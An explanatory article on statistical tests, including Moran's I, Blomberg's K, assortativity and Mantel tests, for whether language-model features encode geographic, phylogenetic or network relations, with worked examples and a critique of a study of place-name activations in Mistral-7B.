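# Testing whether AI model features encode relations, with statistics from geography, evolutionary biology and network science

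## What does it mean to say that a model's features encode a relation?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks, the systems of many simple numerical units behind current language models. Training adjusts the connections between the units automatically, so engineers do not know in advance what a model's internal quantities stand for, and researchers try to find out afterwards. They often report that some of these quantities mirror a relation among the things the inputs describe, so that neighbouring towns, related species or linked concepts produce similar values. Geographers, evolutionary biologists and network scientists have long had statistics for such patterns, and interpretability researchers have begun to borrow them. How much such a statistic can show about a model depends on the exact claim and on how the test treats items that resemble one another because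 they are related.

### From place names to numbers

The running example is *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero, 2025), a study of place names. The researchers gave Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, 20,343 names of towns and villages in the United Kingdom, Italy and four north-eastern US states. Each prompt held one name and its region, such as "Loughborough, England". When a model processes a prompt, every unit in every layer produces a number, called its activation, for each word or word piece. The team recorded the activations of 4,096 units in each of three layers and averaged them over the prompt, so each place had 4,096 numbers per layer. Colouring each town on a map by its number for one unit produces the kind of map that the borrowed statistics can analyse.

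Single units are hard to interpret. One unit in an early layer had high values for New York State and Northern Ireland and very low values for northern Italy, a combination with no obvious name. A common hypothesis is that a layer represents more concepts than it has units, so a concept corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of many units. Here, a feature means a unit or direction that someone proposes as standing for something a person can name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a stricter definition, in which a feature must both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect how the model expresses it. The looser definition is more useful for designing tests, because the strict one requires deciding in advance whether the model uses what the researchers have found.

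A standard tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first. If h is the list of activations for one input, the SAE approximates it as a sum,

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where each d is a fixed direction from a large learned dictionary and each z says how strongly that direction is present. Training forces most of the z's to be zero for any given input. The number zᵢ is the value of feature i, and a place name has one such value for every feature in the dictionary.

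De Sabbata and colleagues trained an SAE with 32,768 features on a middle layer. One feature had very high values across southern Italy and low values elsewhere, although no prompt contained the phrase "southern Italy". Another picked out Wales, but the prompts for places there contained the word "Wales". For every place in the data, 99.53% of the features were zero. Only the remaining 150 or so, called live features, have a pattern to test.

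With a probe, the researcher supplies the answer, say each town's latitude, and fits a simple predictor, usually a weighted sum plus a constant, that estimates it from the activations. If the predictor succeeds on towns not used in the fitting, latitude is decodable from that layer. A flexible enough probe can score well by fitting noise, so Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes and a control run with random labels. Fitting a probe means searching all 4,096 activations for the combination that best matches the map, whereas an SAE learns its directions without any map, and the researcher compares them with geography afterwards.

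### Three claims in one word

A relational structure is a known pattern of closeness among items. A map gives distances, a family tree of species or languages gives shared ancestry, and a network gives links. The analyst turns the structure into a weights matrix, a table with a row and a column for every item and a number in each cell for how close that pair is considered to be. Two towns might get a 1 if they lie within 50 kilometres of each other and a 0 otherwise. The table therefore reflects the analyst's choices as well as the facts. *Spatial evidence that language change is not neutral* (2020), which applies a geographers' statistic to a survey of language use, says that the weights "define what we mean by nearby".

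Someone who writes that features "encode" such a structure may be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the feature's values show a pattern in which items close under the relation have more similar values than distant ones. The evidence is a measure of that similarity, compared with the value expected if the relation were irrelevant. De Sabbata and colleagues wanted to reject the hypothesis that the model had stored its information about places without regard to space, in which case the representation of one place name should not correlate with those of its neighbours.

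A claim about explanation goes further, holding that the pattern does not come from something simpler in the inputs or the training text. The Wales feature passes any test of pattern, but a detector for the word "Wales" would produce the same map. Training text can produce a pattern in a subtler way, because it mentions towns in one region alongside the same languages, institutions and neighbouring towns. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much location information these associations provide. He used static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise the words each word appears near. He averaged the vectors of the words in each place's name and fitted a linear probe for latitude and longitude. The probe accounted for 50 to 59% of the variation in the coordinates of places it had not seen. The same kind of probe reached 87% on the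 activations of the language model Llama-2-7B, so the activations carry more location information, but most of the gain came from putting places in the right country. A map should also order places within a country, but within countries even Llama-2's predictions correlated only weakly with the true coordinates (0.35 for latitude, 0.23 for longitude).

To support a claim about explanation, a researcher has to run the same analysis on simpler candidates and show that they do worse. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), a study of whether language models represent the geometry of technical drawings, includes comparisons with shuffled labels, a model with random weights, and a baseline computed from the raw input alone. Sometimes the simpler candidate does about as well. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scored SAE features of satellite data on how closely neighbouring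 patches of land agree, using Moran's I, a statistic that is near 0 when there is no spatial pattern and near 1 when neighbours match. On one of its two datasets, the median was 0.22 for a trained SAE and 0.21 for a frozen-decoder baseline, an SAE whose dictionary is random and never trained. The trained SAE's features did have a spatial pattern, but the input data were already strongly spatial, with a median of 0.65, and the score does not show that the learned dictionary added anything.

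The strongest claim is that the model uses the relation to produce its output. Decoding cannot establish this, because a layer may hold information that no later step uses. The evidence has to come from intervention, and Barez and colleagues describe two common forms. In amnesic probing, researchers delete the information a probe relies on and check whether the output changes. In activation patching, they copy the relevant part of the activations from one input into another and check whether the output changes accordingly.

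A probe can decode information from features that have little effect on the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B, with the model answering "True" or "False" to factual statements. Removing SAE features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

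A null result from such an experiment is weaker evidence, since another copy of the same information may keep the output unchanged. A relation also requires more evidence than a single feature. If suppressing the southern-Italy feature changed what the model writes about Naples, that would show that the feature matters, but not whether closeness on the map plays any part. Showing that closeness matters would require the effects themselves to be geographical. For example, pushing a town's activations along a direction that tracks latitude should lead the model to name more northerly towns as the town's neighbours.

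### What an ordinary significance test assumes

Even the modest claim about pattern needs a test of whether chance could explain it. The usual test starts with a null hypothesis, which states that the effect is absent, such as "this feature's values have nothing to do with latitude". The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true, not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. By convention, many fields call a p-value below 0.05 significant. At that threshold, a sound test reports an effect in 5% of cases where there is none, which is called its false-positive rate.

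A permutation test obtains the p-value by shuffling. The analyst computes a statistic, such as the correlation between feature value and latitude, then randomly reassigns the feature values to the towns and computes it again, perhaps 999 times. If 4 of the 999 shuffled correlations are at least as strong as the real one, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. The 1 is added to both numbers because the real arrangement is counted too.

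Textbook formulas treat every item as an independent draw, and simple shuffles treat every reassignment of values as equally likely under the null hypothesis. Neither assumption holds for towns. If Lecce has a high value on the southern-Italy feature, then Brindisi, just up the coast, almost certainly has one too, so measuring Brindisi adds very little information.

Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of independent items that would carry the same information. For example, suppose there are 1,000 towns in 20 provinces of 50, and the values of any two towns have a correlation of 0.5 if they are in the same province and 0 if they are not. The effective sample size for estimating an average is then 1,000/(1 + 49 × 0.5), or about 39.

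The classic demonstration comes from evolutionary biology, where researchers in the early 1980s routinely used standard regression to correlate traits such as brain weight and body weight across species. In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, Felsenstein (1985) imagined 40 species in two groups of 20 close relatives, whose ancestors diverged long ago. Two traits change at random along every branch of the tree, neither affecting the other. The two ancestral lines drift apart in both traits during the long separation, and the 20 descendants of each stay near their own ancestor, so a scatter plot of the species shows two clouds. A straight line can always be drawn through the centres of two clouds, so its slope is not evidence that the traits are related. The traits are unrelated within each cloud, but a regression across all 40 species finds a significant slope (p < 0.05) because it treats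 the species as independent, whereas Felsenstein reckoned there were "more nearly 3 than 40 independent points".

He then considered an extreme case in which two species each give rise to 100 nearly identical daughter species. The table has 200 rows, but they amount to only two data points, too few for any correlation to be significant. Sampling 50 of the 200 species at random does not help, because they still descend from two ancestors. Rank-based tests, which many researchers consider cautious, do little better. On the 40 species, one of them fell just short of significance.

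The place-name data have the same structure. Any feature that separates Italian names from British ones, even by spelling alone, will correlate with latitude, summer temperature and olive growing across more than 16,000 towns, but that correlation rests on only about one independent comparison.

The problem also arises in less extreme cases. *Random errors are neither* (Ives, 2022) describes a satellite map of Alaska with 31,486 pixels. Keeping only pixels far enough apart to be nearly uncorrelated would leave about 80, though this understates the information in the map because the discarded pixels still carry some. The paper also reports simulations on a grid of 1,024 cells with strong spatial dependence and no true effect of latitude. Ordinary regression, which ignores the dependence, found an effect in 85% of the runs, whereas a sound test would have found one in 5%.

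In *Phylogenies and biological foundation models*, Avasthi, Bell and colleagues (2025) applied the argument to the training data of biological AI models. The protein families they scored averaged 0.41 on a scale where 1 means that every sequence counts in full.

Shuffling a feature's values is a fair way to test whether neighbours resemble each other at all, because the null hypothesis is independence and shuffling destroys all dependence. It can mislead when a researcher tries to identify what the feature stands for by correlating it with a second variable that also varies smoothly over the map. Shuffled values are no longer smooth, so they correlate with the second variable far less often than an unrelated but smooth feature would. Felsenstein noted that if traits adjust almost immediately to present conditions, ancestry leaves no trace and each species counts as an independent data point.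 The amount of dependence therefore has to be measured in each case.

### Statistics that start from the dependence

Felsenstein's remedy was to compare the differences between species instead of the species themselves. The difference between two sister species reflects only what has happened since they split, so it is independent of the difference between any other pair of sisters. Working down the tree turns eight species into seven independent differences, called contrasts. *Revisiting a Key Innovation in Evolutionary Biology* (Huey, Garland and Turelli, 2019) describes how later biologists modeled the dependence directly and measured its strength, which they call phylogenetic signal. The counterpart in geography is spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to have similar values, and in network science it is assortativity, the tendency of linked nodes to have similar attributes.

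These methods suit the study of model features for two reasons. First, they were designed for dependent data, so they measure the resemblance between Lecce and Brindisi, which would undermine a test that assumes independent data. Second, they take the relation as an input, in the form of a table showing how close each pair of items is. A probe needs a target number for every item, such as its latitude, and a position in a family tree doesn't provide one. A table of closeness can describe a map, a tree or a network, and researchers can test one set of feature values against several rival tables. Ives makes a similar point about regression, that the same model can handle space, ancestry and time with only the matrix of expected resemblances changed.

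Researchers have already applied this method to other linguistic data. *A Kernel Independence Test for Geographical Language Variation* (2016) describes how Grieve, Speelman and Geeraerts introduced Moran's I to dialect research in 2011, using a collection of letters to newspaper editors. Their table had a 1 for every pair of places closer together than a cut-off distance and a 0 for every other pair.

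## What do spatial autocorrelation, phylogenetic signal and assortativity measure?

A weights matrix is one of two ingredients in Moran's I, the usual measure of spatial autocorrelation. The other is a list of values, one for each place. The statistic measures how far neighbouring places tend to lie on the same side of the average:

I = (n/W) × Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here n is the number of places, xᵢ is the value at place i, x̄ is the average value, wᵢⱼ is the entry for places i and j in the weights matrix, and W is the sum of all entries. A place does not count as its own neighbour, so wᵢᵢ is 0. The product (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) is positive when both values are above the average or both are below it, and negative when one is above and the other below. Dividing by the sum of squared deviations removes the units.

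### Six towns on a road

Suppose six towns lie along a road, a feature has the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in that order, and only adjacent towns count as neighbours. The average is 3.5, so the deviations run from −2.5 to 2.5. The products of the deviations for the five neighbouring pairs are 3.75, 0.75, −0.25, 0.75 and 3.75, which add up to 8.75. The weights matrix lists each pair twice, once in each direction, so the sum in the formula is 17.5 and W is 10. The squared deviations also add up to 17.5, so I = (6/10) × (17.5/17.5) = 0.6. If the same values come in the order 1, 4, 2, 6, 3, 5, low and high values alternate, the products add up to −7.75, and I falls to about −0.53.

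With no spatial pattern, the expected value is −1/(n − 1), which is −0.2 for six towns. It is slightly negative because deviations from an average sum to zero, so if one town is above the average, the others are on balance below it. For the 20,343 place names De Sabbata and colleagues used, the expected value is practically 0.

Six values have 720 possible orderings, so a permutation test can check them all. Sixteen of them score 0.6 or more, so the p-value is 16/720, or about 0.022. The 16 already include the real ordering, so there is no need to add 1 to the count. The order 2, 1, 3, 4, 6, 5 scores 0.67, higher than the sorted order, because a town at the end of the road has only one neighbour. Moving the extreme values 1 and 6 inwards puts each of them in two products instead of one.

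The maximum of I need not be 1, because its range depends on the weights matrix and has no general limit, as *A Kernel Independence Test for Geographical Language Variation* points out. *How to measure and test phylogenetic signal* (Münkemüller, Lavergne and colleagues, 2012) calculates the highest value a given matrix allows as n/W times the largest eigenvalue of the matrix after its row and column averages are subtracted. For the six towns, the maximum is about 0.75 and the minimum about −1.08. A score of 0.6 is therefore closer to the maximum than it looks, and scores from two different weights matrices are not directly comparable.

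The analyst can define closeness in other ways, for instance by letting the weight decline smoothly with distance or by giving every place the same number of nearest neighbours. Using a fixed number of neighbours helps when towns are dense in one region and sparse in another. The analyst has to choose the definition before running the test, because trying one matrix after another until the p-value is low enough invalidates the result.

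### Where the pattern lies and how far it reaches

Moran's I is a single number for the whole map. A local version gives each place its own score:

Iᵢ = [(xᵢ − x̄)/s²] × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − x̄)

where s² is the average squared deviation. Anselin, the geographer who introduced local indicators of this kind in 1995, required that they show how strongly similar values cluster around each place and that their sum be proportional to a global statistic. If the weights are scaled to add up to n, the global I is simply the average of the local scores.

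On the road with values 1 to 6, the local scores are 0.77, 0.93, 0.10, 0.10, 0.93 and 0.77. Every town differs from its neighbours by 1, but the two in the middle add almost nothing to Moran's I because their values are close to the average. A local score is high only when a town and its neighbours are far from the average in the same direction. This suits a feature like the one for southern Italy, since its high local scores would mark out the region.

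To test a local score, *Local Moran* recommends keeping the value at place i fixed and shuffling all the others. The other values have an average deviation from the mean of −(xᵢ − x̄)/(n − 1), so the expected local score is a small negative number that depends on the place's own value and the total weight of its neighbours. The local score has no fixed range. Each place gets its own p-value, so a map with thousands of places involves thousands of tests.

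Neither version shows how far the similarity extends, because the weights matrix has already settled which distances count as close. The semivariogram is a curve that covers all distances. For each separation h, the analyst takes the pairs of places that lie h apart, squares the difference in value within each pair, and halves the average:

γ(h) = (1/2Nₕ) × Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

where Nₕ is the number of such pairs. The result, called the semivariance, cannot be negative and has no upper limit. If there is no spatial pattern, the curve is flat at the variance of the values. For the six towns that level is 3.5. The sorted values give 0.5 for adjacent towns, then 2, 4.5, 8 and 12.5 as the separation grows. The curve never levels off because the values keep rising along the whole road.

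The alternating order 1, 4, 2, 6, 3, 5 gives 4.2 for adjacent towns, somewhat above the no-pattern level, but only 0.88 for towns two steps apart, because 1 is two steps from 2, 2 from 3, and 6 from 5. Moran's I does not measure this pattern when only adjacent towns count as neighbours.

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* applies the curve to SAE features of satellite data. It divides each feature's semivariance by the feature's variance, so that the curve approaches 1 at large separations. The curve's starting value, for pixels 10 metres apart, is called the nugget and shows how much immediate neighbours differ. The correlation length is the shortest separation at which the curve reaches about 0.63, where the correlation between two pixels has fallen to about 0.37. It is short for a feature that responds to individual fields and long for one that responds to climate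 zones, a difference that a single Moran's I can easily hide. The sample had no pairs of pixels between 640 metres and 13 kilometres apart, so the curve could not locate a correlation length in that interval.

### The same road as a network

For network nodes with numerical attributes, Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defines assortativity as the ordinary correlation between the values at the two ends of a link:

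r = Σₓᵧ xy(eₓᵧ − aₓbᵧ)/(σₐσᵦ)

In this formula, eₓᵧ is the fraction of links that join a node with value x to a node with value y, aₓ is the fraction that start at a node with value x, and bᵧ is the fraction that end at a node with value y. σₐ and σᵦ are the standard deviations of the values at the starts and ends of links. The coefficient lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means that links form independently of the values. Newman found a coefficient of 0.574 for the ages of 1,141 married couples in an American survey.

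If the six towns are nodes and the stretches of road between them are links, the values 1 to 6 give an assortativity of about 0.78, compared with a Moran's I of 0.6. Both statistics have the same numerator, 1.75, which is the product of two linked towns' deviations from the mean, averaged over the links. Moran's I divides this by the variance over towns, 2.92, while assortativity divides it by the variance over link ends, 2.25. The second variance is smaller because the towns at either end of the road, which have the extreme values 1 and 6, have one link each and the others have two, so the extreme values count half as much. In a network of concepts the effect can be much larger, because the value at a concept with 500 links counts 500 times.

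When six values are shuffled along a fixed road, the assortativity coefficient averages slightly below 0, as does Moran's I. Newman's value of 0 applies to a different null model, in which the links are placed at random.

For attributes that are categories, Newman's coefficient compares the share of links within categories with the share expected by chance:

r = (Σᵢeᵢᵢ − Σᵢaᵢbᵢ)/(1 − Σᵢaᵢbᵢ)

One of his examples is a 1992 study of heterosexual partnerships in San Francisco that sorted people into four racial and ethnic groups. About 74% of the partnerships were within a group. Given how many partnerships each group had, chance would produce about 31%. The coefficient is (0.737 − 0.308)/(1 − 0.308), or 0.62. It reaches 1 when every link stays within a category. The minimum is usually above −1, because with several categories most random links join unlike nodes, so a network with no links within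 categories is not very different from a random one. For the San Francisco figures, the minimum would be −0.44.

Geographers use a closely related measure for yes-or-no data, the join count, which is the number of neighbouring pairs that agree. Dialectologists have used it to map whether speakers have a particular word.

Modularity is the numerator of the categorical coefficient on its own:

Q = Σᵢ(eᵢᵢ − aᵢ²)

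If the road is divided into its low half (1, 2, 3) and its high half (4, 5, 6), four of the five links are inside a group, a fraction of 0.8, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. Q is therefore 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Q is 0 when the fraction of links inside groups equals the expected fraction, and negative when it is lower. Its overall maximum is 1, but the maximum for a particular division is lower. Here it is 0.5, so r is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, which introduced Q, reports that networks with strong communities typically score between about 0.3 and 0.7.

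Assortativity and modularity use the same arithmetic but serve different purposes. Assortativity is measured on categories from outside the network, such as people's ages. Modularity is mostly used to judge groups that an algorithm has found in the links themselves, and an algorithm will divide even a random network into groups. The value of 0 for links that ignore the groups applies only to a division fixed in advance, not to the best of many divisions that an algorithm has tried.

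### Correlating two tables of distances

Moran's I and assortativity need a single number per item. The Mantel test needs only distances. The analyst makes one table of how far apart the items are in the relational structure and another of how different their values are, and then correlates the two tables entry by entry. For items i and j with structural distance dᵢⱼ and value difference δᵢⱼ, the Mantel correlation is

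r = Σᵢ<ⱼ(dᵢⱼ − d̄)(δᵢⱼ − δ̄) / √[Σᵢ<ⱼ(dᵢⱼ − d̄)² × Σᵢ<ⱼ(δᵢⱼ − δ̄)²]

The Mantel correlation lies between −1 and 1. Each town appears in many entries of a distance table, so the entries are not independent. The test therefore shuffles the towns and rebuilds the table instead of shuffling single entries. The correlation averages 0 over all such shuffles.

For the towns with values 1 to 6, the two tables are identical, so the Mantel correlation is 1. Only the sorted order and its mirror image give this result, so the p-value is 2/720, or about 0.003, compared with 0.022 for Moran's I. For the alternating order, the Mantel correlation is 0.06, while Moran's I was −0.53. They differ because Moran's I used only adjacent towns, whose values are unusually different, while the Mantel correlation also used distant ones.

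A steady gradient can give a Mantel correlation of 1 along a straight road, but not across a two-dimensional map. If a feature rises steadily from west to east, two places on the same north–south line have the same value however far apart they are. This is one reason the Mantel test often misses patterns in a single variable. It is better suited to items described by many numbers, for which the analyst can choose any suitable measure of distance. For example, biologists have used it to compare the calls of Amazonian parrots from different regions, computing the distances directly from the sound spectra.

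Representational similarity analysis computes the same kind of quantity. Neuroscientists use it to compare brain activity with models, and AI researchers apply it to neural networks. The researcher presents a set of stimuli, records the pattern of responses to each, and tabulates the difference between every pair of patterns. A second table holds the differences between the same stimuli in another brain area, in a network layer or in people's similarity judgements. The result is the correlation between the two tables, often computed on ranks, and the usual permutation test shuffles the stimulus labels. If the second table holds distances on a map or along a tree, the analysis is a Mantel test. However, the method describes a whole layer, and a high correlation does not identify a feature responsible for it.

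### Drift along the branches of a tree

Biologists can put a table of distances between species into any of these statistics, but their own measures of phylogenetic signal start from a model of how the resemblance might have arisen. In the simplest model, Brownian motion, a trait changes by small random steps along every branch of the tree, and the expected variance of the change is proportional to the branch's length. Two species share only the changes from before their lineages split, so the expected covariance of their values is proportional to the length of their shared history. *Exploring Phylogenetic Signal in Multivariate Phenotypes by Maximizing Blomberg's K* (Mitteroecker, Collyer and Adams, 2024) describes the resulting matrix, V. Its diagonal holds the distance from the root of the tree to each species, and the other cells hold the distance from the root to the last common ancestor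 of each pair.

For example, a tree might have four species in two pairs of sisters. Every species is 1 unit from the root, and sisters share the first half of that history. V then has 1 on the diagonal, 0.5 for sisters and 0 for all other pairs.

Blomberg, Garland and Ives (2003), in *Testing for Phylogenetic Signal in Comparative Data*, introduced a statistic, K, that compares two measures of spread:

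K = observed(MSE₀/MSE) / expected(MSE₀/MSE)

MSE₀ = Σᵢ(xᵢ − â)²/(n − 1)

MSE = (x − â)ᵀV⁻¹(x − â)/(n − 1)

expected(MSE₀/MSE) = [tr V − n/ΣV⁻¹]/(n − 1)

Here â is the estimated value at the root, tr V is the sum of the diagonal entries of V, and ΣV⁻¹ is the sum of all entries of its inverse. MSE₀ is the ordinary spread around the root value, and MSE is the spread that remains after allowing for shared history. If relatives have similar values, the tree accounts for much of the spread, so MSE is small and the ratio MSE₀/MSE is large.

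Felsenstein's contrasts give the same MSE without matrix algebra. In this example, the first pair of sisters has the values 1 and 2, and the second pair has 5 and 6. The root value is 3.5, and the squared deviations from it add to 17. The sisters in each pair differ by 1. Each sister has half a unit of separate history, so the variance of their difference under drift is 1. Each pair therefore contributes 1²/1 = 1. The pair averages, 1.5 and 5.5, differ by 4. Under drift, the variance of that difference is 1.5, of which 1 comes from the shared halves and 0.5 from averaging over the separate ones, so it contributes 4²/1.5 = 10.67. The total is 12.67, and the observed ratio is 17/12.67 = 1.34. The expected ratio for this tree under drift is (4 − 1.5)/3 = 0.83, so K is 1.34/0.83, or about 1.61.

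If the values are 1, 5 | 2, 6, the sisters differ by 4 and the pair averages differ by only 1. The contributions are 16, 16 and 0.67, and K drops to about 0.62. The remaining pairing, 1, 6 | 2, 5, gives a K of 0.60.

A K of 1 means that relatives resemble each other as much as expected from drift along the tree. Higher values mean more resemblance, and lower values mean less. K cannot be negative and has no fixed maximum. Blomberg and colleagues found that most K values for 121 traits from the biological literature were below 1. The values ranged from 0.08, for the duration of lizard head bobs, to 4.02, for the body mass of female kangaroos and their relatives.

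The K expected without phylogenetic signal depends on the tree. It is close to 0 on large trees, but the three pairings of the four species average 0.94, so a K near 1 on this tree would not be evidence of signal. A permutation test gives the right comparison for each tree, provided the tree is large enough. Four values can be assigned to the four species in 24 ways. Swapping sister species, or swapping the two pairs, leaves K unchanged, so there are only three distinct results, each produced by eight arrangements. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 8/24, or 0.33, and no permutation test on this tree can reject the null hypothesis, however closely the values follow the tree.

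In simulations by Blomberg and colleagues, the test needed about 20 species to detect drift 80% of the time. Among the real traits they collected, it found signal in 92% of those measured on more than 20 species but in only 41% of the rest. A low K can still be statistically significant. For 12 Australian skinks, preferred body temperature had a K of only 0.45 but a p-value below 0.001. The body temperature at which the same lizards sprint fastest had a K of 0.10 and a p-value of 0.17.

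Pagel's lambda takes the same matrix and adjusts it until it fits. Every covariance between two different species is multiplied by λ, while the diagonal stays as it is:

V(λ) = λV + (1 − λ)diag(V)

The estimate is the λ that makes the observed values most probable under random drift. The tree is unchanged at λ = 1, while at λ = 0 the species are independent, as if their lineages had all split at the root. To test for signal, researchers usually compare how probable the data are under the fitted λ and under λ = 0. λ has an upper limit because the covariance between two species cannot exceed their variances. This limit is near 1 on most trees, but it is 2 on the four-species tree, where even sisters share only half their history. The estimate is about 1.76 for the values 1, 2 | 5, 6, and the best non-negative value for 1, 5 | 2, 6 is 0.

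K and λ describe one trait, or one feature, at a time. Mitteroecker and colleagues extend K to many measurements by finding the weighted combination with the highest K. Like a probe, this search can fit noise. As the number of measurements approaches the number of species, some combination will have a high K by chance. Mitteroecker and colleagues therefore advise having at least four to five times as many species as measurements. A layer with 4,096 units would need more than 16,000 species, unless the researcher first reduced the activations to a few dimensions.

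### One sum over pairs

Despite their separate histories, nearly all these statistics have the same core,

Σᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ sᵢⱼ

where cᵢⱼ depends only on the relational structure and sᵢⱼ only on the values of items i and j. *LISA Principle* notes that most global measures of spatial autocorrelation are double sums of this kind. Pavoine and Ricotta (2013), in *Testing for Phylogenetic Signal in Biological Traits*, found the same relationship among tests for phylogenetic signal. For networks, Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, writes modularity as a sum over pairs of nodes, and Perozzi and Akoglu (2016), in *Scalable Anomaly Ranking of Attributed Neighborhoods*, do the same for numerical assortativity. In both, the weight for a pair is Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m: the number of links between the two nodes minus the number expected by chance, given that they have kᵢ and kⱼ links and the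 whole network has m.

| Statistic | Weight for the pair, cᵢⱼ | Comparison of values, sᵢⱼ | With no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moran's I | closeness, wᵢⱼ | product of deviations from the average | −1/(n − 1) |
| Semivariance at h | 1 if the pair lies h apart, otherwise 0 | half the squared difference | the variance |
| Mantel correlation | distance minus average distance | difference in value | 0 |
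| Assortativity, numbers | links minus expected links | product of values | 0 for random links |
| Assortativity, categories; modularity | links minus expected links | 1 if the categories match, otherwise 0 | 0 for random links |
| Blomberg's K (denominator) | entry of V⁻¹ | product of deviations from the root value | depends on the tree |

The sums are then scaled differently. The table omits lambda because it is a parameter in V, not a sum, though fitting it involves the same sum as K.

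It makes little difference whether a statistic uses products or squared differences. For deviations a and b, (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab, so a large positive product goes with a small difference unless the values are extreme. The weights matter far more, and they are easy to swap. *Testing for phylogenetic signal in phenotypic traits* (Pavoine, Ollier and colleagues, 2008) showed that Abouheif's test, which biologists had been using on trees, is Moran's I with a particular matrix of closeness between species. On the four-species tree, with a weight of 1 for sisters and 0 for everyone else, Moran's I is 0.88 for 1, 2 | 5, 6, −0.88 for 1, 5 | 2, 6, and −1 for 1, 6 | 2, 5. The average of the three is −1/3, as the formula requires for n = 4.

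If a researcher computes Moran's I for one feature with several competing matrices, the p-values are all based on the same kind of shuffle, but the scores are still hard to compare.

K and λ avoid that last difficulty by assuming a model. Both compare the resemblance between species with what drift along the tree would produce, so a K of 0.5 is meant to have the same interpretation on a tree of 30 species as on one of 300. Moran's I and assortativity assume no process, so they have no such benchmark. Münkemüller and colleagues illustrate the difference by simulating traits that mix drift with random noise. Pure noise gave K = 0, λ = 0 and Moran's I = −0.1. An equal mixture gave K = 0.1, λ = 0.4 and Moran's I = 0, and pure drift gave K = 1.9, λ = 1 and Moran's I = 0.3. The three measures rank the traits in the same order, but a Moran's I of 0.3 looks weak even though that trait evolved entirely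 by drift along the tree.

The benchmark is harder to justify for the features of a language model. A feature's values for a set of species or languages come from training on text, and nothing in that process resembles a trait drifting along the branches of a tree, so a K of 1 is a convenient reference point rather than a prediction. The permutation test that accompanies K does not depend on drift and uses the branch lengths only to weight the differences.

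## Has spatial autocorrelation shown that models encode geography?

The study of place names by De Sabbata and colleagues is the most direct attempt to answer this question for a language model. It started from a conjecture about training text. The Wikipedia pages for Loughborough and Market Harborough, two English towns, both mention "market town" in the first paragraph and "Leicester" in the second, so learning to predict the next word may lead a model to process the two names similarly. If the same holds for places in general, activations should follow Tobler's first law of geography, that near things are more related than distant things. Earlier researchers had fitted probes for latitude and longitude, but these find only patterns that run along the coordinates. Moran's I responds to any cluster of similar values, whether it covers a region or the suburbs of one city.

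### Place names in a language model

The place names came from GeoNames, a public gazetteer, with 6,294 in the UK, 9,959 in Italy and 4,090 in New York, New Jersey, Connecticut and Pennsylvania. Many are ambiguous. Italy has 77 places called San Lorenzo, New York State has a Liverpool, and New Jersey has a Verona. The researchers therefore added a region after every name, using England, Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland for the UK, the province for Italy and the state for the US. They took Mistral-7B's activations from an early, a middle and a late layer (7, 15 and 31), which gave them 12,288 units to test.

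De Sabbata and colleagues computed Moran's I for each unit separately in the three areas. In at least one area, 1,841 units, or 14.98% of the total, had an I of at least 0.3 and a p-value below 0.01. Chance does not explain this number. If each of 4,090 places had eight neighbours, shuffled values would almost always give an I between −0.02 and 0.02. About 1% of units without any pattern would still have p-values below 0.01, but practically none would reach an I of 0.3. They do not state their weights matrix or how they obtained the p-values, which makes 0.3 hard to compare with values from other studies but is unlikely to affect the conclusion that many units have a spatial pattern.

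They then trained their SAE on the activations of layer 15, with 300 passes over the same 20,343 places. They did not hold any places back, because they were not trying to build an SAE that would work on new ones. Of its 32,768 features, 67 (0.2%) passed the same thresholds. De Sabbata and colleagues took this low share as a sign that the model represents geographical information in "a sparse and diffuse manner".

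The share is low mostly because 99.53% of the features were zero for every place. Moran's I is undefined for a feature with no variance (zero divided by zero), so these features aren't evidence either way. About 154 features were nonzero for at least one place, and the 67 with spatial patterns are roughly 43% of them, nearly three times the share among the original units. Counted this way, spatial patterns were common in the SAE.

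The number of live features also casts doubt on how sparse the SAE was. Its settings allowed up to 2,048 non-zero features per place, but only about 154 features were ever non-zero, so the limit had no effect by the end of training. The SAE was closer to an ordinary compression of 4,096 activations into about 150 numbers than to a large dictionary of specific concepts. De Sabbata and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and suggest that a small dataset on one subject may not need so many features.

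### The region in every prompt

A more serious problem is that neighbouring towns nearly always had the same region in their prompts. Any unit that responds to the region will have similar values for neighbours, regardless of what the model encodes about the towns themselves.

This effect alone can produce a very high Moran's I. Suppose a unit's value depends only on which province a place is in, and each province's value is arbitrary. If every place's neighbours have equal weights that add up to 1, Moran's I is roughly the share of neighbouring pairs that lie within one province. This is because the product of the two places' deviations from the mean averages the full variance for those pairs and about zero for pairs that cross a border. Italy has a little over 100 provinces, so each contains about 90 of the places in the data. If a province is treated as a ten-by-ten grid of places, and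 each place's neighbours are the four beside it, 90% of the pairs lie inside the province and I is about 0.9. A unit could therefore pass the threshold of 0.3 even if the province accounted for only a third of its variance.

Averaging over the prompt adds to the effect because the average includes the activations at the region's own word pieces. If "Wales" is one of five word pieces in a prompt, its activations make up a fifth of the average.

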